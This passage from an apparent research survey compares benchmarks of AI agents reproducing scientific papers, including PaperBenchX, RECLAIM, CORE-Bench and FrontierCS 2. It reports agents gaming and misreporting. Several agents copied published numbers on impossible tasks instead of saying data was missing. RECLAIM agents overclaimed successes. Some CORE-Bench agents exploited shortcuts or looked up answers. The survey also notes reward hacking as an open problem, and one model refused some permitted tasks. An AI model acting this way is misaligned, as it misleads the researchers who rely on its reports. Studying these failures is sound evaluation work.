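| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | 64.4% | 41.7% | 46.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 69.9% | 45.3% | 55.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | 72.1% | 50.4% | 58.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.7% | 52.8% | 59.1% | 14.0% |

Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0% and 5.4% differ by about 88 points. The threshold alone accounts for roughly 41 of those points, since the model's average score was 46.8%. An agent that scored 85% on every task would have a partial score of 85% and a full rate of zero.

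Another 18 points separate the partial score from the modeling score, which is the part of PaperBenchX closest to what Code-Dev grades. Agents do worst on validation, which has no counterpart in Code-Dev and, judging from the averages, seems to carry around two thirds of the weight in PaperBenchX. The film review rubric from the previous section shows the same effect. If an agent wrote both pieces of code correctly but its script crashed at once, it would score 100% on Code-Dev and 50% on the full rubric, and under the PaperBenchX rule it would not have reproduced the paper.

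The remaining gap of about 29 points between the modeling score and the Code-Dev score has no single explanation. The two evaluations differ in field, software, rubric, time limit, scaffold and judge. PaperBenchX also credits modeling only where the second run's files support it, which is stricter than reading the code.

The three models also rank in reverse order on the two benchmarks, with Qwen3.8-Max first on Code-Dev and last on PaperBenchX. The set-up may explain some of this. Wu and colleagues ran the Qwen model in Claude Code, which is Anthropic's scaffold, and their judge is one of the models in the table. Fable 5 refused 14% of the tasks, and the score for those comes from Claude Opus 5, which took over automatically. Each agent also made only one attempt per task, and the full rates in the table correspond to just 5, 9, 11 and 13 papers. The table is therefore weak evidence about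 which model is best, but better evidence that a high Code-Dev score doesn't guarantee success once someone runs the code and checks the science.

Even agents that get the set-up and simulation mostly right usually fall short of 90% overall. Of the 304 attempts that earned at least 80% for both modeling and execution, only 53 passed that mark. In a task about a smartphone with eight antennas, GPT-6 Astra ran real simulations and recovered several secondary results, such as the isolation between antennas, but the antennas didn't work at the intended frequencies. The agent had defined a critical length and never used it in the model. A judge that only read the code might well have missed this error.

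Longer runs didn't help much either. Fable 5 averaged 112 turns per task and came within about a point of the partial score of GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 349. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 373 turns and scored 45.5%.

### Papers whose authors released no code

RECLAIM's hardest tier comes closest to the situation in which someone would need an agent to rebuild a paper, because none of its 33 papers has released code. A model is therefore less likely to have memorized the code than in PaperBench, which only forbids agents to look at it. Otherwise, Salunkhe and colleagues set the same kind of task as in the SharpZO example, in which the agent knows the target number but has to find the settings that produce it. The GPU allowance varies by experiment, up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100.

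Papers often report results for several model sizes and datasets, so Salunkhe and colleagues asked agents to reproduce only the cheapest experiment that still supports each paper's main claim. Even so, the four agents succeeded in only 13 of 132 attempts. The best agent reproduced 5 of the 33 papers (15%), and the next best reproduced 4 (12%).

These agents ran on cheaper models than the strongest available, and stronger models would probably do better. PaperBenchX gives some idea of how much better, because it tested a later version of RECLAIM's best overall model. That version, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, fully reproduced 7 of 93 papers, compared with 13 for GPT-6 Astra.

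Agents failed more often because they didn't check their work than because they ran out of computing time. Across the benchmark, unsuccessful attempts used an average of 29% of their GPU allowance, and on the most demanding experiments the agents used just 6%. A language model read the run records and sorted them by what went wrong. In 38 of the 132 attempts without code, the agent wrote the method but never compared any part of it with a number in the paper. In another 24 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 10 it never started one.

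Agents that succeeded in rebuilding a method first checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper, and only then used GPU time on the full experiment. In the film review example, an agent could train the classifier on all the reviews and check whether it reaches the published 84%. If it reaches only 71%, something is wrong with the loading or training code, and there is no point in testing the filter yet.

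A prompt could instruct agents to work this way. RECLAIM doesn't show whether that would help, because all four agents had the same prompts and no version required intermediate checks. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* argues that a prompt alone isn't a reliable way to preserve progress or check evidence, and introduces a structured workflow to do both.

### Replica and Faraday

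Models can also be trained to replicate research. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), from the company Inherent, describes how Falck and colleagues built a set of training and test tasks called Replica and used it to train Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters. The first version of Replica has 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science, including weather forecasting and materials research. In each task, the agent has to recreate a figure from the paper without seeing the original, using limited time and computing power.

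Faraday directs a coding agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, rather than doing all the coding itself. On held-out tasks, it scored higher than both GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, each set to extra-high reasoning effort. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday with a weaker coding agent, GPT-5.4-mini, and it still worked when they switched to GPT-5.5.

The comparison with plain Codex is more informative because both sides use the same coding agent. Faraday must be adding something, either through better decisions about what to try or through the extra computation that supervising takes. Faraday's instructions to Codex also respond to what has happened so far in the run, which a fixed prompt can't do. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those instructions from the effect of more computation, and it doesn't include a carefully written fixed prompt telling Codex to work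 the way Faraday makes it work.

A language model grades each replication using a rubric that another automated step generates for the task. The grade covers the figure, experimental design, faithfulness to the paper's claims and sensible use of resources. In a human study, this judge agreed with people more than a simpler judge did. But the grading may favor Faraday, because Falck and colleagues also used this judge to reward Faraday during training, while nobody trained Claude or Codex on the judge's grades. Testing on new papers shows that Faraday didn't just memorize its training tasks, but it could still have learned what earns high grades from this particular judge. Inherent itself lists reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the job, among the problems it is still working on.

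### Social science results

Agents appear to do much better on social science. Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold on 48 papers from economics and political science journals. The Institute for Replication, which organizes checks of social science papers, had already confirmed that the authors' code reproduced the results. The agents got the original data as well as the methods description and the empty tables.

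Most of the important numbers in these tables are regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing, such as a policy, is associated with another, such as turnout. Between 75% and 91% of the agents' coefficients had the same sign as the original, compared with 68% for a program that always guessed "positive". The best agent, GPT-5.4 in an open-source scaffold called OpenCode, produced more than 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the original, the range of the usual 95% confidence interval.

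These percentages leave out the coefficients that an agent failed to produce. The best agent produced 86% of the required coefficients, so it got the sign right for roughly 78% of the full set. Falling within the confidence interval is also a loose standard when the original estimate was imprecise. If a paper reports an effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5, an agent's estimate of −0.4 is still inside the interval, even though it has the opposite sign.

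Kohler and colleagues also graded each number by its percentage error, with an A for anything within 2% and a B for anything within 20%, and averaged the grades over each table and paper. Even for the combinations that did best on this measure, only about a fifth of papers averaged an A, while 63% averaged an A or a B. Social science looks much less different from the other fields when the standard is a close match across a whole paper, because a fifth is much closer to PaperBenchX's 14% than the headline 91% is, although the measures aren't equivalent.

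This task is still likely to be easier because the agent is given the data, most of the analyses use standard statistical methods, and the empty tables show which results to calculate. The papers are also a favorable sample, since humans had already reproduced all of them with the code.

The results can also change from one run to the next. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 of the papers. For more than 80% of the tables, the grade changed by at most one step. But 25% to 32% of the pairs of individual coefficients from different runs of the same agent differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. So a small lead for one agent after a single run could easily disappear in the next.

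### What papers leave out

An agent that works from the paper alone can fail because the paper leaves out information it needs. Kohler and colleagues had a language model find the cause of each wrong number by comparing the agent's code with the original code. It attributed the largest group of errors to papers that described the original code incompletely or incorrectly, and the second largest to mistakes by the agents.

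One paper's dataset recorded party membership as a number, and the authors didn't mention in the text that 200 meant Democrat. Claude Code guessed 100 and OpenCode with GPT-5.4 guessed 200, so only OpenCode analyzed the right people. Another paper reported an F-statistic, a measure used in testing regressions, without specifying which version. The authors' software had calculated one version, and Claude Code used a Python package that calculated another.

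The exact shares are uncertain. When people checked a sample, they agreed that 49 of 53 discrepancies were real and meaningful, but they confirmed the stated cause in only 33 of 49 cases and were unsure about another 10.

Machine learning papers have similar gaps. Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computing each RECLAIM experiment would take, but only 20 of the 100 papers gave enough information to read it off directly.

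*What Papers Don't Tell You* describes more generally what is missing. It borrows the idea of tacit knowledge from Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, and calls a decision tacit if an agent can't make it correctly from the paper alone but could with enough additional material. There are three kinds of tacit knowledge, each harder to recover than the last. The examples in the table apply them to the film review paper.

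| Kind of knowledge | What the agent needs besides the paper | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | The papers it cites, and their code | The authors reused an earlier project's filter, which measures length in words |
| Somatic | Feedback from running its own code | Training becomes unstable unless the learning rate starts low |
| Collective | Many other implementations from the same field, and feedback from running them | Everyone in the field removes duplicate reviews first, so nobody mentions it |

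The same paper presents a system called PaperRepro that has a step for each kind. It works out which parts of the cited projects it can reuse or adapt, then runs and repairs its code, then looks for common practices across groups of similar papers. On 40 test papers, the performance of its code differed from that of the authors' code by 10.04% on average, a 24.68% improvement on the strongest competing system. PaperRepro doesn't work from the paper alone, since it draws on a library of other people's code, but a human researcher would do that too, and PaperBench's rules allow it.

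Under this definition, what counts as missing depends on the agent. A model that has read thousands of similar projects in training may already know that people in the field remove duplicates, so a paper that omits this step does it no harm. Kohler and colleagues saw something similar. Every agent worked from the same descriptions, but the stronger agents made fewer errors that traced back to vague papers and more often guessed correctly what the authors had done.

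Benchmark designers also fill in some of the gaps before the agent starts. PaperBench has its page of clarifications from the authors, and the experts behind PaperBenchX wrote detailed specifications of what to simulate and report. These still left some choices to the agent, but vague papers can't explain all of the low scores on PaperBenchX. In a task on a component that passes light between an optical fiber and a chip, the agent running on Kimi K3 had the best set-up of all, but one of its simulations returned "not a number" instead of a value. For that task, Wu and colleagues advise solving and checking one case before running all 39.

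## How well do agents do when they are given the authors' code?

If the authors' code works, the best agents can now rerun it almost every time. On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, the best-known test of this, the top score rose from 21% in September 2024 to 95% in December 2025. Agents do less well with messier code, and in 2025 they did much worse with code that had parts deleted.

### What CORE-Bench measures

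*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish their code as a "capsule" with the data and software it needs. The team started with 5,090 capsules and kept only those that met ten criteria. For example, the code had to be in Python or R, finish within 45 minutes and run correctly on the team's machines. They then made three tasks from each paper, 270 in total, that give the agent different amounts of help.

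| Level | What the agent gets | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output |
| Medium | The code, a Dockerfile (a recipe for installing the right software) and instructions for using it | Run the code and find the answers |
| Hard | The code and its README file | Install the software, work out which command to run, run it and find the answers |

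The agent answers questions about the output, such as a model's test accuracy after ten rounds of training or a correlation shown in a plot. It passes a task only if it answers every question correctly, and each task has at least one question that it couldn't answer by guessing.

The correct answer is whatever the code produces, even if the paper reports something else. If the film review script printed 85% where the paper has 87%, the agent would have to answer 85%. RECLAIM is harder in this respect, because its agents must reach the number in the paper, and nobody has confirmed beforehand that the released code produces it. This may partly explain why RECLAIM's best overall agent reproduced only 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models.

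Working code is also less common than readers might assume from CORE-Bench. Siegel and colleagues found that volunteers in a 2022 reproducibility challenge had fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine learning papers with released code and data.

Some programs give slightly different numbers each time they run. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran every capsule three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. For three runs, the interval is:

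mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

Here s is the standard deviation of the three results, and the multiplier of 4.30 is large because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If the film review code gave 86.8%, 87.0% and 87.2%, the mean would be 87.0% and s would be 0.2, so the grader would accept anything from about 86% to 88%. If all three runs gave exactly 87.0%, s would be zero and the interval would contain only 87.0%. Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that vary between runs, so the grader had almost no tolerance on the other 164.

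### Nine faulty tasks

In the first tests, the best agent scored 60% on the easy level and 21% on the hard one. It used GPT-4o with CORE-Agent, a scaffold that the team had adapted to the benchmark with custom prompts and tools.

About 15 months later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on the hard level. The automatic grader gave it 78%, compared with 42% for the same model in CORE-Agent. Carlini noticed that some answers marked wrong were right. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's team confirmed problems in nine tasks. In eight of them, the grader could reject valid answers because of tiny rounding differences or because the question had more than one reasonable interpretation. The ninth needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked, so the team removed that task. Grading by hand raised the score to 95%,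 with two tasks still unsolved, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

The run cost $87, or about $2 per paper, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, whereas one attempt by o1 to rebuild a PaperBench paper cost about $400 in model use.

Nobody had noticed these faults in 2024 because the agents were too weak. Suppose an agent can never get credit for nine of 45 tasks, a fifth of the benchmark. An agent that can do 20% of the tasks would lose about four percentage points, which are easy to miss among its many real failures, whereas one that can do 95% would lose 19 points, and most of its apparent failures would be grading errors. The team therefore recommends checking the last unsolved tasks of any benchmark by hand.

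### The 2026 audit

The December corrections dealt with mistakes that had lowered the agent's score. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, also looked for points that agents hadn't earned. They used language models to search the agents' logs for suspicious passes and failures, then read the flagged logs and all the failed attempts themselves. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one defect.

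Seven of the 15 errors were in the grading. Four were tasks that could not be solved, for example because data or software was no longer available, and three were unclear or mistaken questions. The last was a wrong answer key, which gave the lowest value on an axis when the question asked for the highest.

Some tasks had shortcuts that let an agent pass without reproducing anything. In one task, the agent had to name the blue line in a plot, and it could guess the name from the plotting software's default color order. In another, it could get the answer by counting rows in a spreadsheet that came with the code.

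Because 20 of the 45 tasks had shortcuts, the 95% score could have been much too high. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Scores stayed close to the maximum, with Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent passing all 39 tasks and several other agents missing only one. So the agents can do this kind of work, but the benchmark is no longer much use for ranking them by accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for an agent that passes 38 of the 39 tasks runs from 87% to 99.5%.

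Agents might also have become good at the benchmark's three fields in particular, since developers had been adjusting their prompts and scaffolds to it for over a year. Nadgir and colleagues tested this with CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), which has ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. The 12 agents they tested, all in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, each failed at most three of the 19 tasks, scoring between 84% and 100%. The team had removed five tasks after studying answers that Codex agents got wrong, which probably raised the scores a little. Most of the fields are new, but the tasks have the same form as before, so the set is a weak test of how agents handle disorganized code.

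In the logs, agents passed 95% of the time when they found the cause of an error and changed only what was necessary, and 68% of the time when they gave up on the authors' code and wrote their own version. The gap was just as large on the 26 papers where agents had tried both approaches, so it probably didn't arise just because agents rewrote code that was especially difficult.

Agents were poor judges of their own success. Five Codex agents passed 93% of their attempts in repeated runs, but their stated confidence averaged 32% when the team asked them afterwards. None could reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In RECLAIM, by contrast, most agents claimed many more successes than the auditor confirmed.

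### Less tidy code from social science

CodeOcean capsules are unusually easy to run because the website makes authors specify the software their code needs. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) used more typical code, from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The researchers removed the papers' titles and authors' names but left the code as it was. Many packages were missing software or used file paths that worked only on the authors' computers.

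To make sure that a failure was the agent's fault, they kept only results that were identical in three manual runs. They also added ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code was missing, and the correct response to these was to say so. The total was 221 tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right, but it got every task right for only 78.0% of the papers. This is close to what one would expect if its mistakes were independent, since the average paper has four tasks and an agent with 93.4% accuracy on each would get all four right about 76% of the time.

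GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex did much worse than Claude Code, succeeding on 62.1% of tasks and 35.8% of papers. In 17.8% of the tasks it never got the code to produce an answer, whereas Claude Code always did. Yet on CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex scored 97.4% and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 92.3%. The messier packages may have caused the reversal. Alizadeh and colleagues also blocked web searches, which Nadgir and colleagues allowed, and they gave the two agents different prompts. Codex needed extra guidance on how to write a script that would run. No controlled test separates these explanations, so the 31-point gap is weak evidence about which product is better at rerunning code.

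Memorized answers probably don't explain the high scores. Both agents did about equally well on papers published before and after their training data ended. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code to identify the papers from the anonymous files, it gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for only 11%.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested Claude Code and Codex on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench. Both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. Without that information, Claude Code dropped to 88.9% of tasks and Codex to 76.5%. The team suspects the agents looked up answers or inferred them from the papers' identities. If so, scores on v1.1 could be somewhat inflated too, since its agents could search the web. But removing the identifying information may also have made the code harder to run. The share of tasks Codex couldn't complete at all rose from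 zero to 16.7%.

### When the agent can see the expected result

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran their own benchmark with the original paper included, so the agent could see the published results. In another version, they added a prompt that encouraged the agent to try other defensible analyses and choose the results that "most closely align" with the paper. Each figure in the table is an average of three runs.

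| What the agent got | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, paper and the added prompt | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Access to the paper helped the agents a little overall, perhaps because it explained how the files fit together. But it hurt their performance on the impossible tasks, where they often copied the published number instead of reporting that data or code was missing.

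Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the added prompt made both agents less honest about impossible tasks, but their evidence supports this only for Codex. When Codex had the paper, its score fell from 90.0% with the ordinary prompt to 60.0% with the added prompt, or from 27 correct responses out of 30 to 18, on only ten different tasks. Claude Code scored 70.0% with the paper and the added prompt, which they compare with the 100% it scored without the paper. But it scored 63.3% with the paper and the ordinary prompt, so there is no sign that the added prompt made it worse. The added prompt also seems to have made Codex more persistent, since it failed to produce an answer in 0.5% of all tasks, compared with 12.2% when it had the paper and the ordinary prompt.

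### How much time an agent saves

People can also rerun a paper with an agent's help. Nadgir and colleagues tested this in a small randomized study, in which five of them tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers. They made 25 attempts by hand and 25 with GPT-5.4 in Codex, each limited to three hours. When working by hand, they could search the web but couldn't use generative AI.

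The manual sessions took an estimated 2.11 times as long as the sessions with an agent. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the manual sessions hit the time limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. Using an agent probably reduced human effort even more than it reduced session time. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work once the person had started it, so the person could have spent most of that time on something else.

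The agents were especially useful for installing software and getting the code to run. They at least partly solved 112 of the 114 problems they recorded, while the people working by hand left 11 of their 60 unsolved.

Every agent received the same prompt, with instructions not to change the scientific logic of the code and to stop and consult the person after two or three failed attempts to fix the same error. In one session, the agent spent a lot of time on an approach that didn't work, then stopped as instructed and suggested another, which succeeded once the person approved it. The study didn't test agents without these instructions, so it can't show how much of the time saved was due to the prompt.

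The main weakness is that the participants were also the study's authors. They knew which condition they were in and may have had expectations about the outcome. The team also had no independently verified results to compare with, so the study measured speed and recovery from problems but not whether the final numbers were right. The team chose only papers whose code they expected to run in under 45 minutes, so the findings may not apply to experiments that take days.

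### Thousands of economics papers

In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used an automated workflow to check 4,452 packages of code and data from five leading economics journals. A language model reran the calculations and compared them with the published results. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

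The workflow could flag 78% of the articles even if very few of their numbers were wrong. An economics article and its appendix can contain hundreds of numbers, and the total counts a typing error in an appendix table the same as a wrong main result. Suppose that an article reports 150 numbers and that each has a 99% chance of matching when someone reruns the code. The chance that all of them match is 0.99^150, or about 22%, so the workflow would flag 78% of such articles. Real articles vary much more than this example assumes, and some of the flags may be the workflow's own mistakes.

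Schwartz and colleagues also used the rerun code to test how fragile the results were by removing small amounts of data from the analyses in 1,908 articles. In 963 of these articles, removing a single unit of data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. In 496 articles, the workflow found a way to make a calculation more than ten times faster without reducing its accuracy. It also suggested extensions of the original analysis for 923 articles, although a suggestion that fits an article's assumptions isn't necessarily worth pursuing. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, and the team is still revising the workflow and its results.

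At this scale, an agent will meet many papers with incomplete materials, which CORE-Bench leaves out. O'Connell's *ClaroAI-Bench* includes them in the score. The benchmark has 35 biomedical papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in areas like genomics, medical imaging and epidemiology. Its rubric covers whether the data is findable and accessible, whether the code is available, whether the agent can recreate the software environment, and whether the results reproduce. Most of these criteria depend heavily on what the authors released, so a low score could reflect a problem with the paper rather than the agent.

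### Removing part of the code

AutoExperiment tests a task between rerunning a paper's code and rebuilding it. Kim and colleagues deleted up to five functions, averaging 26 lines each, and the agent has to rewrite them. The table shows the pass rates with one and two functions missing. The last column is the square of the one-function rate, which would be the expected pass rate for two functions if the agent had the same, independent chance of getting each one right.

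| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | Expected for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

Most of the steep fall follows from the rule that every function has to work, although Kim and colleagues see it as a sign that the task gets much harder as it approaches full rebuilding. With five functions missing, the same calculation gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an expected pass rate of 0.6%, and most of the models did fall to almost zero. With two functions missing, the actual rates are still somewhat lower than expected, possibly because the functions interact or because each attempt has to reproduce more results when more functions are missing.

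These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the pass rates are out of date, but the calculation applies to newer agents too. An agent that wrote each function correctly 95% of the time would still complete only 77% of the tasks with five missing functions.

Agents also needed the paper more when more code was missing. With one function missing, they could often work out what it should do from the surrounding code, and they did fairly well without the paper. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the one-function tasks on its first attempt and 48.2% when given five attempts. To benefit from repeated attempts, an agent would need to recognize its best one, and the models Kim and colleagues tested could do so only some of the time.

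### Beating the authors' code

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also deletes code, but it requires the agent to improve on what was removed. The project, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, has 48 public tasks in areas such as databases, cryptography, robotics and machine learning. All but one come from published work. For each of those 47, the team deletes the code for the paper's main contribution, leaves the rest of the repository intact and keeps the deleted code as a hidden reference.

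The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit versions of its code at any point and gets a score on a set of development tests for each one. At the end it chooses one version, which the judge runs on a final set that includes cases the agent hasn't seen. The agent passes only if this version meets the threshold on every measure in every case.

The thresholds may require an improvement on only some measures. One task is based on SVG-EAR, a method for making AI video generation faster. The agent's version must run in at most 96% of the time the authors' code takes, but its image quality can be very slightly lower. An agent that reproduced the deleted code perfectly would fail this task, because its version would be no faster. A failure in FrontierCS 2 therefore doesn't mean the agent couldn't reproduce the paper. The thresholds also make memorization less useful, since remembering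 the authors' code isn't enough to pass.

Mang and colleagues tested 12 agents, once per task. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code did best, passing 58% of the tasks. Every agent failed the same 16 tasks. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaderboard covered 20 models by early December. Opus 5.5 had passed 28 tasks, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had passed 26 each. With one run per task, a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

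Many attempts failed narrowly. Most attempts that scored better overall than the authors' code still missed at least one threshold. On the SVG-EAR task, for example, GPT-6 Astra produced every test video faster than the authors' code, with better average image quality, but it failed because the quality of two videos fell outside the limits.

Some of the passes involved new ideas. One task concerns a system that lets people look up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry they want. In the authors' version, every reply includes extra values, and the user needs only one of them. An agent running on Muse Wonder 1.0 made every reply smaller by replacing these values with two checksums, a technique that disk storage systems use to recover lost data. Most of the agents passed this task, but no other passing agent reduced the data by nearly as much. The larger reduction doesn't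 count for more in the pass rate, and GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher score with a much smaller one.

A result can also pass while being worse than the original in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. In a task to design a circuit that decides which network packet to send next, Opus 5.5 made the fastest circuit and received the highest score. But its circuit was among the largest, and it can't handle as many priority levels as the authors' circuit was designed to handle. Gemini 4 Argon's circuit was also faster than the authors' and was about the same size.

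## What is a static prompt baseline, and how strong is it?

Researchers often compare a new method with a static prompt baseline, which can be a full agent or a single call to a language model. Some of these baselines are very strong. In one study, a single automatically written prompt for a recent model clearly beat about a third of published software engineering techniques. Others hurt performance. Eight hand-written prompts for checking and improving a plan lowered a system's score on PaperBench. A baseline's strength depends largely on which model receives the prompt and what the prompt's writers intended it to do.

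### Prompts taken from earlier work

The easiest baseline to use is the benchmark's own prompt, because its scores are already published. *ReproAgent* (2026), which presents a system for reproducing papers, takes its scores for the BasicAgent and IterativeAgent baselines from the original PaperBench report. On a paper about adaptive pruning, the new system scored 67.8% on Code-Dev and BasicAgent scored 16.6%. But ReproAgent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't exist when Starace and colleagues ran the PaperBench experiments, so the 51-point gap includes any improvement in Anthropic's models between the two experiments.

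Researchers can also use the prompts of the best earlier method as the baseline. For rebuilding papers, this is often the Paper2Code project's PaperCoder, which splits the work into planning, analysis and coding, with hand-written system prompts for each step. *PaperCompiler* (September 2026) still treated PaperCoder as its strongest competitor. The comparison used Paper2CodeBench, the Paper2Code team's set of 90 papers from three 2024 conferences. PaperCompiler's largest relative gain over PaperCoder was 13.8%, when the judge could see reference code. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two general systems for software development, scored much lower than PaperCoder, so PaperCompiler's gain would have been much larger if they had been the only baselines.

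### A prescribed order of work, and a single call

Other baselines are simplified versions of the new method. In *ResearchCodeAgent*, Gandhi, Shah and colleagues (2025) built an agent that adds a published method to existing code and revises its plan after every step. They tested it on three methods. The simplest method groups training images of clothes by attribute, the next replaces half of each training image with noise, and the hardest, called FLAG, makes small adversarial changes to graph data during training.

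The "prescribed path" baseline has to work in a set order. For FLAG, its prompt is almost the same as the agent's. The main addition is an instruction to read the files, write a skeleton with a function for each part of the method, then fill in and check the functions. The baseline keeps the agent's tools, so comparing the two comes close to testing the effect of that one instruction.

The other baseline is a single call to a model without tools. The prompt contains the method description, pseudocode, a description of the data, and the existing code and its performance, followed by one sentence asking the model to edit the code. The model can't run the edited code or correct its mistakes.

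| Approach | Code ran without errors | Reviewers rated the code high quality | Edited lines that needed no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 46.9% | 46.9% | 57.9% |
| Prescribed path | 31.3% | 0% | 31.9% |
| Single call | 18.8% | 37.5% | 62.2% |

The last column is what Gandhi and colleagues call "time saving", but their formula counts lines of code rather than hours.

The single call was a strong baseline on the two simpler methods. For the clothing images, reviewers rated all of its code high quality, compared with 75% of the agent's. On FLAG, however, none of the single call's code ran. This difference isn't visible in the average over all the tasks, and the agent could have seemed unnecessary in a study with only easy tasks.

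The prescribed path did badly on quality even though it had the tools. Gandhi and colleagues take this as evidence for flexible planning, but as with Kim and colleagues' fixed pipeline, a different order might have worked better. The samples are also small. All the per-task percentages for the baselines are multiples of 25, which suggests four attempts per task, compared with eight for the agent. If so, the prescribed path produced working code in 5 out of 16 attempts and the agent in 15 out of 32, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in quality, 0 out of 16 against 15 out of 32, is less likely to be chance. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would respond to the same instruction.

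### Eight hand-written prompts that didn't carry over

The clearest evidence on hand-written prompts in paper reproduction comes from *Enhancing Automated Paper Reproduction via Prompt-Free Collaborative Agents* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, December 2025). It compared two ways of checking and improving PaperCoder's work, both using GPT-4.1.

PaperCoder's planning stage produces four documents: an overall plan, a software design, a task breakdown, and a configuration file with the training settings. The Paper2Code team had already written eight prompts for improving these documents with Self-Refine, a general technique in which a model criticizes its own output and then revises it. Each document has one prompt for the criticism and one for the revision.

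Lin and colleagues replaced these with two agents that reuse PaperCoder's existing system prompts. The first agent receives the paper, a step's system prompt and its output, then lists every requirement in the prompt that the output doesn't meet. The second agent revises the output to fix those problems. For the film review paper from earlier in this report, if the system prompt for the configuration file requires all the training settings and the file has no learning rate, the first agent should report the omission and the second should add the value from the paper.

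Both agents follow templates that the team wrote, so the method isn't literally "prompt-free". But the same templates work for every step, so adding a stage doesn't require a new pair of prompts.

| Version | PaperBench Code-Dev | Paper2CodeBench (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCoder alone | 68.2% | 3.84 |
| Plan improved with the eight hand-written prompts | 65.5% | 4.05 |
| Plan improved with the reused prompts | 72.3% | 3.94 |
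| Code improved with the reused prompts | 74.7% | 4.29 |
| Plan and code improved with the reused prompts | 78.6% | 4.34 |

The hand-written prompts improved PaperCoder on Paper2CodeBench, where they beat the reused ones, but made it worse on PaperBench. Lin and colleagues compare their best PaperBench score, 78.6%, with the 65.5% for the hand-written prompts. But the 78.6% includes improvements to the code, while the hand-written prompts covered only the plan, so the fair comparison is between 72.3% and 65.5%.

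This smaller gap is probably real. The reused prompts beat the hand-written ones on 16 of the 20 papers, and if the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Whether improving the plan helps at all is less clear. The reused prompts beat unmodified PaperCoder on only 11 of the 20 papers, and the hand-written prompts beat it on 10.

Lin and colleagues think the hand-written prompts were overfitted to Paper2CodeBench and so worked poorly on the different papers in PaperBench. They didn't test this, and their own results make it doubtful that the difference in papers was the cause. All of PaperBench's papers come from ICML 2024, as do a third of Paper2CodeBench's. On that third, the hand-written prompts raised the score from 4.09 to 4.26, while the reused prompts lowered it to 4.00.

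A difference in grading seems a more likely cause. Paper2CodeBench's judge rates the code out of five, while PaperBench's judge checks it against hundreds of specific requirements. The hand-written prompts also have the model rate each planning document out of five, which may push it toward work that earns a good overall rating but misses some specific requirements. Grading the same code with both methods could test this.

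### One prompt against 35 published techniques

A baseline prompt can also get stronger without being edited if researchers give it to a newer model. Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *What Survives the Next Model?* by trying to replace each of 35 techniques with a single prompt. The techniques all use language models and came from the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). The tasks included writing code, repairing programs and finding bugs, but not reproducing papers.

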